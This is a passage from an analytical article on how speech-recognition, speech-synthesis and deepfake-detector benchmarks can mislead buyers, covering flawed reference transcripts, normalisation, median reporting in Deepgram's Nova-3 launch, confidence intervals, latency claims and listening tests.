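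On VoxPopuli, correcting the transcripts lowered the error rate of Deepgram's Nova-3 by 5.2 points and raised that of Google's Chirp 2 by 1.4, so Nova-3 gained 6.6 points on Chirp 2 although neither product had changed. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why Chirp 2's error rate rose. Chirp 2 may leave out repeated words, which the corrected transcripts include, or it may have learned to reproduce the old transcripts' mistakes, as some models do. Lebryk and colleagues flagged errors in 40% of the old VoxPopuli transcripts and about 3% of their words.

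Correcting a transcript also takes judgement. Artificial Analysis kept real repetitions ("the the") and speakers' grammatical slips, but deleted fragments such as the "evac-" in "evac- evacuate". It dropped a third set, which consisted of meetings, because correcting it would have required too many such decisions. The firm released its corrected transcripts for the two public sets, so anyone can check its decisions on them.

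### Vendors that correct the answers

AssemblyAI ran into the same problem. After it launched Universal-3 Pro, some customers reported that the new model did worse on their tests than the older Universal-2. Staff listened to the audio, and by AssemblyAI's account the vast majority of the new model's "errors" were spoken words that the human transcribers had missed. This is plausible given what Artificial Analysis found in public test sets.

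AssemblyAI now offers customers a tool called the Truth File Corrector ("truth file" is the company's term for a reference transcript). The customer uploads recordings and references, the Universal-3 Pro model transcribes the recordings, and the tool displays every passage where the model's transcript and the reference differ. The customer listens to each passage and decides whether the model, the reference or neither was right. The company suggests reusing the corrected files to compare vendors.

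That last suggestion is risky because the tool never displays a passage where the output of AssemblyAI's model and the reference contain the same mistake. Suppose a reference of 10,000 words contains 100 mistakes. AssemblyAI's model repeats ten of them, a rival repeats a different ten, and both get every other word right, so they are equally accurate. The customer uses the tool and fixes the 90 mistakes that AssemblyAI's model did not repeat. AssemblyAI's model is now scored as having no errors, because the ten words it got wrong still match the reference. The rival is scored as having 20 errors, made up of the ten words it got wrong and ten it got right where the reference is still wrong. The measured error rates are 0% and 0.2%, a gap that can change the order near the top of some leaderboards.

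AssemblyAI also makes "better truth files" its first recommendation on a marketing page, *Is your WER benchmark lying to you?* A chart further down the page shows its own Universal-3.5 Pro in first place with a WER of 4.35%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe with 5.34%. AssemblyAI doesn't say on the page who checked the references behind the chart. There is no evidence that it corrected them in its own favour, but a buyer would need to know how it had guarded against doing so by accident.

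One safeguard is to rebuild the reference without the help of the product under test. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, did this in a test of live dictation. One person read 106 English messages aloud, and the researchers wanted the reference to record what the reader said, including slips. A program proposed changes to the script wherever several recognisers' transcripts departed from it in the same way, and a listener accepted or rejected each proposal. The researchers then rebuilt the reference eleven times, each time leaving out one recogniser's votes and rescoring that recogniser. No WER rose by more than 0.3 points. That is reassuring about the test as a whole, but the order of the three best entries still depended on which recognisers' votes counted.

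### What people said and what they meant to say

Two flawless transcribers can produce different texts. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repetition and false start, while a clean transcript leaves them out. A recogniser gets extra errors if it omits them when the reference is verbatim, or includes them when the reference is clean.

AssemblyAI reports results for clean and verbatim reference transcripts separately, so its newest model has two English averages, 5.2% (clean) and 6.5% (verbatim). Most of the recordings differ between the two groups, so comparing the averages doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. However, both groups include a set of webinars that AssemblyAI describes in the same words, so these are probably the same recordings. The table gives the WER in per cent and the rank among 15 systems.

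| System | Webinars, clean reference | Webinars, verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.9 (1st) | 6.0 (12th) |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 6.0 (2nd) | 5.1 (9th) |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 6.5 (joint 3rd) | 7.6 (15th) |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | 9.2 (8th) | 2.8 (1st) |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 9.9 (joint 11th) | 3.5 (2nd) |

Cohere could truthfully announce first place on webinars, and so could AssemblyAI.

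Some products let the customer choose the transcript style. In the dictation test, ElevenLabs' recogniser had a WER of 12.8% against the script on its default setting and 5.1% with a setting that removes fillers and repetitions. Google's Gemini had the lowest WER against the script, 3.9%, in a mode that cleans up the text. Gemini's default mode had the lowest WER against a transcript of what the reader said, 3.7%, though its lead over the clean-up mode could be due to chance.

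The choice of transcript matters most for people who stutter. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran eleven open models on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter and scored them against both verbatim and cleaned transcripts. One NVIDIA model came first against the verbatim transcripts, with an error rate of 17.2%, but fifth against the cleaned ones (27.4%). Another, Canary, came first against the cleaned transcripts (13.9%) and second against the verbatim ones (22.0%). The researchers attribute this to the models' design. Canary predicts each word partly from the words before it, so it tends to leave out repeated syllables, while the other model relies more on the sound at each moment. Canary would suit someone dictating an email, but a speech therapist who needs to know which syllables caused trouble would want the other model.

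Testers can also score a recogniser against several human transcripts of the same audio. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) proposes this so that a recogniser doesn't lose marks merely for following a different style. Its authors work at Rev, which sells transcription. The method costs more because someone has to transcribe everything several times.

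### Normalisation

The format of the text causes similar problems. Suppose the reference is "mister smith owes twenty dollars" and the software writes "Mr. Smith owes $20." A person would call this a perfect transcript. A program that compares the raw text matches only "owes" and counts four errors in five words, with three substitutions ("Mr." for "mister", "Smith" for "smith" and "$20." for "twenty") and one deletion ("dollars"). Normalisation removes these errors step by step.

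| Cumulative step | Text compared with the reference | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mr. Smith owes $20. | 4 | 80% |
| Remove capitals | mr. smith owes $20. | 3 | 60% |
| Remove full stops and write out titles | mister smith owes $20 | 2 | 40% |
| Write amounts in one form | mister smith owes twenty dollars | 0 | 0% |

In Kuhn and colleagues' test of commercial services, the average WER on real recordings was 21.8% for the raw text and 11.3% without capitals and punctuation. The Whisper normaliser, with some additions for German, lowered it to 10.2%. More than half of the errors in the raw score were therefore differences in format. A reader who compared one vendor's raw score with another's normalised score could conclude that the second made half as many mistakes, even if the two were equally accurate.

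Within a single test, normalisation affects every product, so it often changes the ranking much less than the scores. When Mansoor and colleagues applied the Whisper normaliser to their dictation results, every WER fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points, but the order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98, where 1 means the same order). Products with similar scores can still swap places, because formatting affects some more than others. OpenAI's live recogniser wrote 45% of the script's digits as words, such as "seven" for "7", and number formats made up 16% of its errors, compared with about 5% for ElevenLabs and Zoom.

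Many testers start from the Whisper normaliser, which OpenAI built for its own model. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, acknowledges the risk that the normaliser suits "Whisper's peculiarities". OpenAI's researchers compared the normaliser with one from an outside project. The two gave similar results on most datasets, but on three, including Switchboard and CallHome, OpenAI's lowered the Whisper models' error rates significantly more, partly because it treated "you're" and "you are" as the same.

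The normaliser also misses many harmless differences. *MU-BENCH* (Li and Ray, 2026) examined about 20,000 cases from phone calls in five languages in which a recogniser's text differed from the reference. The Whisper normaliser reconciled 23% of them. A language model told to ignore formatting differences reconciled 49%, including many email addresses, which one transcript might write with an "@" and another with the word "at". Artificial Analysis has added its own rules, for example to match "7:00pm" with "7pm" and to accept both "Mateo" and "Matteo".

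In some other scripts, the Whisper normaliser deletes parts of words. It replaces every character that Unicode classes as a "mark" with a space, and in Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam these marks include vowel signs. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows the effect on the two-word Malayalam sentence for "This is an example", which the normaliser breaks into five fragments. If a recogniser gets a vowel sign in the second word wrong, its WER is 50% before normalisation and zero afterwards, because the sign has been removed from both texts. A wrong consonant would still count, but as one error in five instead of one in two.

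The researchers measured the effect with small Whisper models that developers had tuned for each language. Normalisation lowered the WER by 4.5 points in English, 10.7 in Hindi, 21.3 in Tamil and 34.1 in Malayalam. Meta used the same routine to evaluate its MMS and Seamless models, and AssemblyAI used it for its older Conformer-1. The routine made both companies' results in Indian languages look better than they were, though nothing suggests that either company intended this.

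Many words in these languages have more than one accepted spelling, which can distort scores in the opposite direction. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), experienced transcribers corrected a model's output and left valid spellings alone. The model's WER was on average 20.4 points lower against these corrected texts than against the original references. Some of that gap came from mistakes in the originals and from unclear audio. A reference made by editing one model's output also tends to suit that model, so it would be a poor basis for comparing the model with its rivals.

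Readers can allow for a normaliser's faults only if they know which normaliser the vendor used. Nikkel (2025), in *Deepgram vs OpenAI vs Google STT*, points out that OpenAI had not said how it normalised the text when it claimed that GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest WER in most languages. Deepgram, which published the article, had left the same information out of its own launch post for Nova-3 four months earlier.

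### Entities, meaning and language models as judges

Because WER counts all mistakes equally, testers have looked for measures closer to what customers need. The entity error rate suits software that acts on what a caller says, because a wrong digit in an account number can send a payment to a stranger. But it doesn't measure errors in the rest of the transcript, and testers must decide when an entity counts as correct.

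That decision can affect scores more than real differences between products do. In AssemblyAI's entity test of finished recordings, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came 12th of 14. It had the lowest error rate on people's names, 11%, but missed 66% of amounts of money and 47% of phone numbers. In AssemblyAI's streaming test, a Scribe v2 model got only 3.5% of phone numbers wrong. The recordings differ, but a recogniser is unlikely to get so much worse at recognising digits when it has more time. Scribe v2 probably wrote the numbers in a format that the scoring program counted as wrong. AssemblyAI warns that differences in style still affect this metric.

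Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *VoiceCodeBench* by accepting any form from which software could recover the exact value. They work at Besimple AI, which built and paid for the benchmark. It has 300 recordings, totalling 5.6 hours, in which 85 people read workplace messages containing 1,482 items such as email addresses, file paths and amounts of money. A language model decided whether each item was recoverable. People checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with all 200. Here are five of the 19 entries, in per cent.

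| System | WER | Items recovered | Recordings with every item recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro (batch) | 4.3 | 84.5 | 50.3 |
| Google Chirp 3 (batch) | 5.8 | 88.8 | 60.3 |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe (streaming) | 5.9 | 91.8 | 68.7 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (batch) | 6.9 | 91.6 | 67.7 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 (batch) | 8.2 | 90.9 | 68.7 |

AssemblyAI's model has the lowest WER of the 19 entries but ranks twelfth on items recovered. Nova-3 ties for the most recordings without a wrong item, even though its WER is nearly twice AssemblyAI's. Scribe v2 is near the bottom of AssemblyAI's entity table but comes second here. Across all entries, the rank correlation between WER and items recovered is −0.28. Perfect agreement would give −1, because a better model should have a lower WER and recover more items.

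The −0.28 depends on scoring rules. An earlier version of the paper covered 12 systems, used an ordinary WER and reported −0.73, a fairly strong relationship. For the new version, the researchers added seven systems and changed WER to ignore differences in the items' format. The benchmark is also deliberately hard. Over half of the failures involved web addresses, commands, email addresses, file paths and postal addresses, while the systems together recovered 94% of numbers, dates, amounts and measurements. A restaurant that takes bookings by phone would therefore find the products more alike than a software company would.

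Hugging Face added the test to its leaderboard in December. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper recovered 87.3% of the items and Parakeet 78.8%. In Baumgartner and colleagues' results, Whisper had a WER of 5.8% and Parakeet 9.3%. The recovery rates were almost the same in both sets of results, although the testers used different language models as judges. Whisper's WER was nearly twice as high in Hugging Face's results, probably because the scoring rules were different.

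Other measures count any error that changes the meaning. They are usually called semantic WER, although methods vary. Fixed rules can't easily separate misleading errors from harmless ones, so testers now often use a language model to do this.

Li and Ray tested how well this works. Li is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ray is at Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents. Their benchmark, mu-bench, has 4,270 utterances from phone calls in which people played bank customers, speaking English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese or Mandarin. A language model marks a significant error when a transcript changes the meaning of an utterance or misspells a name, code or similar item. One native speaker per language rated a sample of 1,847 transcripts without knowing which product each came from.

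The judge's agreement with these people was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Treating any remaining difference between normalised texts as a significant error gave 0.53. WER scored 0.67 when the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same transcripts. That is the fairer comparison with the judge, even though choosing the cut-off this way favours WER. The judge still missed about a quarter of the errors that people considered significant.

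The two measures also differed on which utterances were hard. When callers gave details such as names, codes and dates, the average WER was lower than for other speech (15.0% against 18.7%), but the share of utterances with a significant error was much higher (28.6% against 17.0%). An email address may be only a few words long, and one wrong letter makes it useless.

Using a judge adds more choices that can affect the results. When Li and Ray replaced their judge with a smaller model, it found only 58% of the significant errors instead of 76%, so a vendor could lower every product's error rate by using a smaller judge. The language model that normalised the text was given the reference, and its rewriting removed 12 of 263 significant errors, though the researchers found that this didn't change the ranking. But a vendor that wrote its own instructions for the judge and used its own recordings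 could try several versions and publish the one it liked best. Both benchmarks publish their instructions and transcripts, which at least lets others rerun the judging.

### The Nova-3 launch

Deepgram's launch of Nova-3 in February 2025 shows how much the choice of average matters. In the launch post, Deepgram's Francisco reported a test on 2,703 audio files totalling 81.69 hours, which is large by the industry's standards. The post says the files cover "nine distinct domains" but lists ten: air traffic control, conversational AI, drive-thru, finance, medical, meetings, phone calls, podcasts, video and voicemail. The mismatch may be just a slip, but Deepgram doesn't give the number of files or the error rate for any of the ten.

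The headline figures were median error rates. In streaming, Nova-3 had a median WER of 6.84% and the next-best competitor 14.92%. On finished recordings the medians were 5.26% and 10%. Deepgram turned each pair into a relative reduction:

(14.92 − 6.84) / 14.92 = 54.2%

(10 − 5.26) / 10 = 47.4%

The arithmetic is right, and choosing the next-best competitor was stricter than choosing an average one. (The summary at the top of the post gives 54.3%, which no pair of medians that round to 6.84 and 14.92 can produce, and a paragraph on prices gives 53%.) But a relative reduction doesn't show how many errors there were to begin with. A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both reductions of 50%, though the first removes one error per hundred words and the second removes 20. Nova-3 had a large lead in streaming, about eight errors per hundred words, and a lead of just under five on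 finished recordings.

The median is the middle score when the files are ranked from best to worst. Suppose a product's error rates on five files are 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, while the mean is 90 / 5 = 18%. The median would still be 5% if the worst file were at 100%. A rival that scored 6% on every file would have a median and mean of 6%. Most customers would prefer the rival because of its much lower mean, even though its median is slightly higher.

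A third option is to add up all the errors and divide by the total number of words. If the first four files had 1,000 words each and the last had 100, the product would have made 360 errors in 4,100 words, or 8.8%. The same transcripts can give an error rate of 5%, 8.8% or 18%, depending on the method.

Reporting the median is defensible, because a single file with a faulty reference, or one on which the software got stuck repeating a phrase, can have a WER of several hundred per cent and dominate the mean. The median shows a customer what to expect from a typical file, and Deepgram used it for its competitors too. But a call centre also has to deal with its worst calls, and nobody can tell from Deepgram's post how bad those were. Deepgram could have reported the mean as well in one more line. AssemblyAI's *Benchmarks* (2026), for instance, gives a mean of 5.6% and a median of 4.9% for Universal-3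 Pro. Deepgram announced Nova-3 Medical in the same way as the earlier model, with a median WER of 3.45% and 63.6% fewer errors than the next-best competitor, which puts the competitor at about 9.5%.

The press release, Deepgram's *Introducing Nova-3*, repeated the 6.84% and 5.26% but left out the word "median". It presented the results as Deepgram's own. However, *Deepgram Introduces Nova-3 Speech-to-Text Model*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, attributes the 5.26% to "independent benchmarking". Biometric Update wrote that Deepgram "backs up its PR with evaluatory bona-fides" and quoted the press release as the evidence. Readers of the trade press couldn't tell that the figure was a median or, in Speech Technology's case, that Deepgram had measured it.

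Others have since tested Nova-3 on their own recordings. Nikkel, writing for Deepgram, fairly reported two of these tests, one by Artificial Analysis and one by Voicewriter, which makes a dictation app. Voicewriter's test used about half an hour of audio. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

| Tester and recordings | Nova-3 | Best other result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Common Voice, 2025 (only Deepgram, OpenAI and Google compared) | 12.8 | 8.9 |
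| Voicewriter, technical language, 2025 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| AssemblyAI (a competitor), ten sets with clean references, 2026 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| AssemblyAI, 17 sets with verbatim references, 2026 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Baumgartner and colleagues, workplace messages, 2026 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Mansoor and colleagues, streamed dictation scored against the script, 2026 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Mansoor and colleagues, the same dictation scored against the words spoken, 2026 | 9.6 | 3.7 |

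These figures don't refute Deepgram's, because the recordings are different, most of the scores are not medians, and by 2026 Nova-3 was competing with much newer models. But they show that Nova-3's lead of about 50% did not apply generally. Nova-3 came first in only one row, by 0.1 points. Deepgram's claim that it handles specialised vocabulary well has more support, from that row and the VoiceCodeBench result.

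Averaging over languages can also hide a product's strengths. Nova-3 had the highest rate of significant errors among the nine entries on mu-bench, 28.0%. That is the mean of its rates in five languages, including Vietnamese and Mandarin, where they were above 50%. In English its rate was 3.9%, which ranked third among the six products tested on finished recordings.

### How much a small lead means

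Deepgram published no confidence intervals, which would show how far its results might have varied by chance. Nova-3's lead of five to eight points across 2,703 files is unlikely to be due to chance. A confidence interval measures only the variation expected from picking different files of the same kind, so it wouldn't show whether that kind of file suited Nova-3.

Chance matters much more when leads are small. The Artificial Analysis accuracy test has about eight hours of audio, or some 72,000 words at 150 words a minute, so a lead of 0.1 points is about 72 words. In the February results, four consecutive models had error rates of 2.9%, 3.0%, 3.1% and 3.2%. If errors fell at random and independently, two equally good products with error rates of 3% would score within about 0.18 points of each other in 95% of tests, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be luck.

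Real errors aren't independent. All the products transcribe the same audio, so a hard passage tends to raise every product's error count and has little effect on the differences between them. That makes the differences more reliable than the simple calculation suggests. But errors also cluster in particular recordings, as in Soniox's videos, which makes the differences less reliable. Just six earnings calls make up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis score. If a model made 2.4 more errors per hundred words on one of those calls, perhaps because of one speaker's accent, its overall score would rise by 0.1 points.

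The paired bootstrap deals with both effects. A program draws recordings at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. It calculates the difference between the two products' scores on that set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown a difference between the products.

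AssemblyAI publishes such intervals for most of its comparisons and says that it never presents a tie as a lead. On clean references it treats scores of 5.0%, 5.0%, 5.2% and 5.3% as tied. In its streaming test, one of its models got 3.55% of medical terms wrong, compared with 4.00% for Soniox's. That is a relative reduction of 11%, but the interval runs from 1.6 points better than Soniox to 0.67 points worse. AssemblyAI doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so with dozens of rivals and test sets a few of its apparent leads will be due to chance. It also draws files individually even where several may come from one speaker, which can make the intervals too narrow.

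Li and Ray drew whole phone calls instead, because all the utterances in a call share a speaker and a phone line. Their test separated 32 of 36 pairs of entries, but not Microsoft's Azure (17.0%) and ElevenLabs (17.3%). They also sent every recording to five of the services twice in a row. OpenAI's service returned a different transcript for 45% of the repeated requests and ElevenLabs' for 20%, and error rates changed by up to 0.4 points. A 0.1-point lead over one of these services might therefore disappear if the same test were run again.

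## Claims about response time, natural voices and fake-voice detection

Vendors also advertise how fast their products respond, how natural their voices sound and how reliably they detect fake voices. Testers agree much less on how to measure these qualities than on how to measure speech recognition, where they agree on a formula for the error rate.

### Response time

A caller to a voice agent notices a single delay, the silence between the end of a question and the start of the answer. That delay is the sum of several steps. Suppose the agent takes 500 milliseconds to detect that the caller has finished and isn't just pausing, the recogniser takes 150 to return its text, the language model takes 400 to start its reply, the synthesiser takes 120 to produce the first audio, and sound takes 80 to travel over the network in both directions. The caller waits 1.25 seconds, but the company that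 sells the synthesiser can truthfully advertise a delay of 120 milliseconds.

The delay also varies from one reply to the next, and a median hides the slowest replies just as it hides the worst files in an accuracy test. One reply in twenty takes longer than the 95th percentile. In a call with 20 replies, the chance that at least one takes longer than the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, if the delays are independent. An agent with a median of half a second and a 95th percentile of three seconds would therefore leave most callers in silence for three seconds at least once. (In practice, slow replies tend to come together when a server is busy, so they would annoy fewer callers but annoy them more.)

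A vendor can make a speech recogniser faster by accepting more errors. If the recogniser finalises its text as soon as the audio stops, it will be fast but often wrong, because it has no time to make revisions. Artificial Analysis therefore reports delay and word error rate together in its streaming test. It measures delay from the end of speech, which a separate program, Silero VAD, detects. It takes one measurement when the first text arrives after that point, which may be a provisional partial, and another when the first text that the service marks as final arrives. Here are some of the measurements for final text from June 2026.

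| Service | Delay (seconds) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Flux | 0.02 | 7.4 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 0.06 | 6.7 |
| Soniox Realtime | 0.06 | 11.9 |
| Cartesia Ink-2, external endpoints | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| Cartesia Ink-2, semantic endpoints | 0.21 | 3.6 |

Deepgram could advertise the fastest service and Cartesia the most accurate. A buyer who accepted a delay 0.07 seconds longer than Flux's could have half the errors, which would be worthwhile on nearly any phone line. Some services were worse on both speed and accuracy. Soniox's, for example, took three times as long as Flux and made more errors.

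A few models, such as Mistral's, are much less accurate in their first partial transcript than in the final one. The vendor of such a model could quote the partial transcript's delay next to the final transcript's error rate, although no customer would get both at once.

This measurement also leaves out the time an agent spends working out whether a pause is the end of the caller's turn, which was the longest step in the example above, because timing starts only once Silero VAD has detected the end of speech. Cartesia's Ink-2 appears twice in the table, presumably because one version judges from the words whether the speaker has finished, while the other is told by outside software. The second version is faster, but a buyer who chooses it still needs something else to make that decision.

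Vendors' own claims are harder to compare because each company can choose what its timings include. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that their company's two detectors of synthetic speech take 89 and 118 milliseconds per clip. They call both faster than Resemble AI's DETECT-3B Omni, which takes 1,164 milliseconds. Neural Defend timed its own products on its own hardware. Podonos, which sells evaluations of voice products and runs the leaderboard behind the comparison, timed Resemble's product over the internet, so that figure includes network delay. Selvarajan and colleagues disclose this difference and describe vendors' timings as "indicative". Resemble's detector may well be slower, but these figures can't show by how much.

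Pindrop, another seller of detectors, cites the same leaderboard in *Video conferencing security when you need it most*, telling customers that the "independent" benchmark ranked it "the fastest most accurate commercial detector". In June, four detectors had more than 95% accuracy. Of these, Pindrop's had the shortest delay, at 282 milliseconds, but also the lowest accuracy. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* described the timings as "measured under our conditions", but Selvarajan and colleagues list the 282 milliseconds as Pindrop's own measurement. If they are right, an independent party published the speed without checking it. By October, seven detectors were both faster and more accurate than Pindrop's on the published figures.

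Deepgram cites latency tests run by an outside party, Coval. Jilani, in *Aura-2 Leads Coval's Real-Time TTS Benchmarks*, reports that Deepgram's Aura-2 voice had the lowest latency in these tests and that its latency varied little. This is better evidence than a vendor's own timing, and the result on variation is useful, but the tests cover only the synthesiser's part of the caller's wait.

### Listening tests for synthetic voices

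Testers ask listeners whether a voice sounds natural, because no formula can measure this. In the most common test, each listener rates clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the tester averages the ratings into a mean opinion score.

Scores from different studies are not comparable, because they depend on the question listeners are asked, the other clips they have just heard and the voices they are used to. Mohammadamini, Shamsi and Tahon (2026) adapted an open model with roughly eleven hours of speech per voice, and their three synthetic Central Kurdish voices scored between 4.01 and 4.08. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) gave its highest score for acoustic quality, 3.37, to Cartesia's commercial Sonic 3.5. This difference does not show that the Kurdish voices sound better. The Kurdish listeners rated how close each voice was to real human speech, while the other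 study's listeners rated naturalness, audio quality and the absence of glitches. Real recordings of the three Kurdish speakers scored only 4.34 to 4.42, so a score of 4.1 was fairly close to the highest achievable in that test.

Vendors still publish such scores without this context. An older comparison page from Unreal Speech, a speech synthesis company, gave its competitor Play.ht 4.17 for fiction and 3.48 for conversation, and attributed the scores to "comprehensive, professionally-conducted evaluations". Readers can't interpret these scores without knowing who the listeners were, what they were asked and which sentences they heard. The gap between fiction and conversation does show how much the choice of text can matter.

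Public claims can also go further than the careful study behind them. Asadpour (2026), in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, compared the Kurdish paper with the files and descriptions released alongside it. The paper calls its best voice "marginally better" than the others. On the download page, which most developers read first, the same voice "achieved the highest overall subjective score" and is recommended for general use. The scores were 4.08 and 4.06. The 88 listeners gave 3,101 ratings in all, about 900 for each synthetic voice, with a standard deviation of about 1. With that many ratings, two equally good voices would differ by up to 0.09 points by chance in 95% of tests, even if every rating were independent.

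Asadpour also noticed that each synthetic voice scored 0.33 or 0.34 below the real recordings of the same speaker. The ranking may therefore reflect how much listeners liked the three speakers. Nobody outside the project can repeat the test because the sentences are unpublished, though the paper does report the test's question, number of listeners and confidence intervals.

### Blind voting

Pairwise voting does away with the five-point scale. A listener hears the same text in two unnamed voices and picks one. The tester then converts the votes into ratings, usually with the Elo system from chess. In the standard version, voice A beats voice B with probability

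1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where A and B are the two ratings. According to Spokes.wiki's *Artificial Analysis — Text-to-Speech Leaderboard* (2026), Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS led that leaderboard in June with a rating of 1,227. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had 1,217, and the fifth-placed voice, from Inworld, had 1,199. By the formula, listeners would prefer the leader to Google's voice 51.4% of the time and to the fifth-placed voice 54% of the time. If two voices met only each other, a tester would need about 4,600 votes to distinguish 51.4% from a coin toss, and about 600 to distinguish 54%. (Votes against other voices help too.) Even when a lead is real, a buyer who picked the fifth voice would still please almost half the listeners.

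The result also depends on the samples, the listeners and the question they are asked. According to *Inworld passed Eleven v3 on naturalness*, the samples on Artificial Analysis' arena are short, the operator supplies the text, and the voters are whoever visits the site. A bank whose agent reads account numbers to elderly customers could get a different ranking. In Podonos' *Natural ≠ Preferred*, American listeners judged Deepgram's Aura 2 the most natural but preferred Rime's Arcana v3.

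Results also vary by language. Askable, a user research company, found that Inworld's TTS-2 came third among Spanish listeners and eighth among French ones. French listeners called it robotic in 14% of comparisons, and Spanish listeners did so in 4%.

Ayllon and colleagues, who work at the voice company Hume AI, tried to separate these qualities. They collected more than 785,000 ratings of 31 synthesis systems and configurations. At least three listeners rated each clip, without knowing which product they were hearing. No system reached the top five in all seven groups of tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash led in acting and expressiveness but was not in the top five for keeping a voice recognisable when it whispers or shouts. Kokoro-82M, a small open model, came first for stability over long passages, by 0.01 points. The researchers used each provider's default voice, so they judged a company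 that offers a hundred voices on only one.

Synthetic voices sometimes beat people in such tests. In another Askable study, eight of 17 synthetic voices scored higher than the original human recordings. When Askable asked raters to explain their choices, they said they liked the clean audio. The human recordings had background noise, hesitations and accents that some raters found unfamiliar. The study therefore largely compared clean recordings with untidy ones, although a vendor could describe the result as "better than human". To compare the voices themselves, a tester would have people read the same text in the same acoustic conditions. The Kurdish test came closer to this by using audiobook and studio speakers, and the real recordings won every time.

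### Scoring a voice with a recogniser

Hiring listeners costs money, so developers often use a speech recogniser for part of the evaluation. The recogniser transcribes the synthesised speech, and developers compare the transcript with the text the synthesiser was given. A low error rate suggests that the synthesiser produced the right words clearly, but the rate also includes the recogniser's own mistakes.

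Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured how large that part is in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*. They took human recordings of 500 sentences from LibriSpeech, had two open synthesisers, F5-TTS and Kokoro, speak the same sentences, and transcribed all the speech with a recogniser called OWSM. In the human recordings, OWSM missed 1.5% of common words but 33% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On sentences from FLEURS, it missed 67% of the very rare words. A developer who saw only a synthetic voice's errors on unusual names would blame the voice for many words that the recogniser would have missed whoever spoke them.

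The researchers then added two other recognisers and left out words that none of the three transcribed correctly from the human recording. Judged by OWSM alone, F5-TTS got 10.1% of the remaining very rare words in LibriSpeech wrong, and Kokoro 13.4%. The figures fell to 3.4% and 4.7% when a word counted as correct if any of the three recognisers got it right. Part of the fall is automatic, because three recognisers have more chances than one to get a word right. Up to half of the remaining errors may be differences in spelling, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". Others look real, including a "Phoebe" that came out as "fuby". The researchers had not yet run a listening test to confirm which errors were real.

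The extra recognisers could change a ranking. With a single recording of each sentence, OWSM alone found more errors in Kokoro's speech than in F5-TTS's (2.3% against 1.5% of all words that could be judged), but with all three recognisers Kokoro had fewer (0.4% against 0.6%). Borodin and colleagues don't compare the two synthesisers, because they ran them in different ways, but a vendor comparing its voice with a rival's would face the same problem.

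Synthetic voices make more errors on words that the recogniser misses in human speech. The other two recognisers detected synthesis errors in 4% to 5% of the LibriSpeech words that OWSM had missed in human speech, and in 0.2% of those it had recognised. Ignoring the missed words would therefore discard many of the errors that a buyer most needs to know about.

The Kurdish project used the same recogniser to draft the transcripts that the voices learned from, which people then revised, and to grade the finished voices. Asadpour warns that Kurdish spelling leaves some vowels open, and if the recogniser always resolves them in one way, the voices can learn the same pattern from its transcripts. The recogniser would then mark a wrong vowel as correct because it matches the recogniser's own reading.

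The recogniser was also more accurate for some speakers than for others. On real human speech it got 1% and 2% of characters wrong for the two audiobook narrators but 9%, give or take eight points, for the studio speaker. The published error rates were 3.7% for the female narrator's synthetic voice and 5.6% for the studio speaker's. By Asadpour's account, these rates are averages over seven categories of speech, one of which is the real recordings. The recogniser's errors on those recordings therefore partly account for the studio voice's higher rate. Publishing the error rate on human speech separately would have made this easy to see, and a second recogniser with different training data would have helped with the circularity.

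Using language models that can process audio is a newer way to judge voices. Ayllon and colleagues found that the models' ratings matched people's most closely when there was a stated right answer, such as a number the voice should have read out. For expressive delivery, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when the researchers removed the tests in which the text or instructions revealed the emotion.

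### Detectors of fake voices

Banks, call centres and employers buy software meant to tell synthetic speech from real speech. It can miss a fake (a false negative) or flag a real voice (a false positive). The seller sets the threshold for flagging a voice, and a lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real voices. NPR (2024) found a similar trade-off when it tested several detectors on cloned voices of its reporters. After NPR named the cloning service it had used, the vendor AI or Not released an updated model that caught most of the fakes but also misjudged more of the real voices.

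Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and flags real voices equally often. Random guessing would give 50%. The measure makes detectors look slightly better than they would in use, because the tester sets the threshold using the correct answers, whereas a customer has to choose one in advance.

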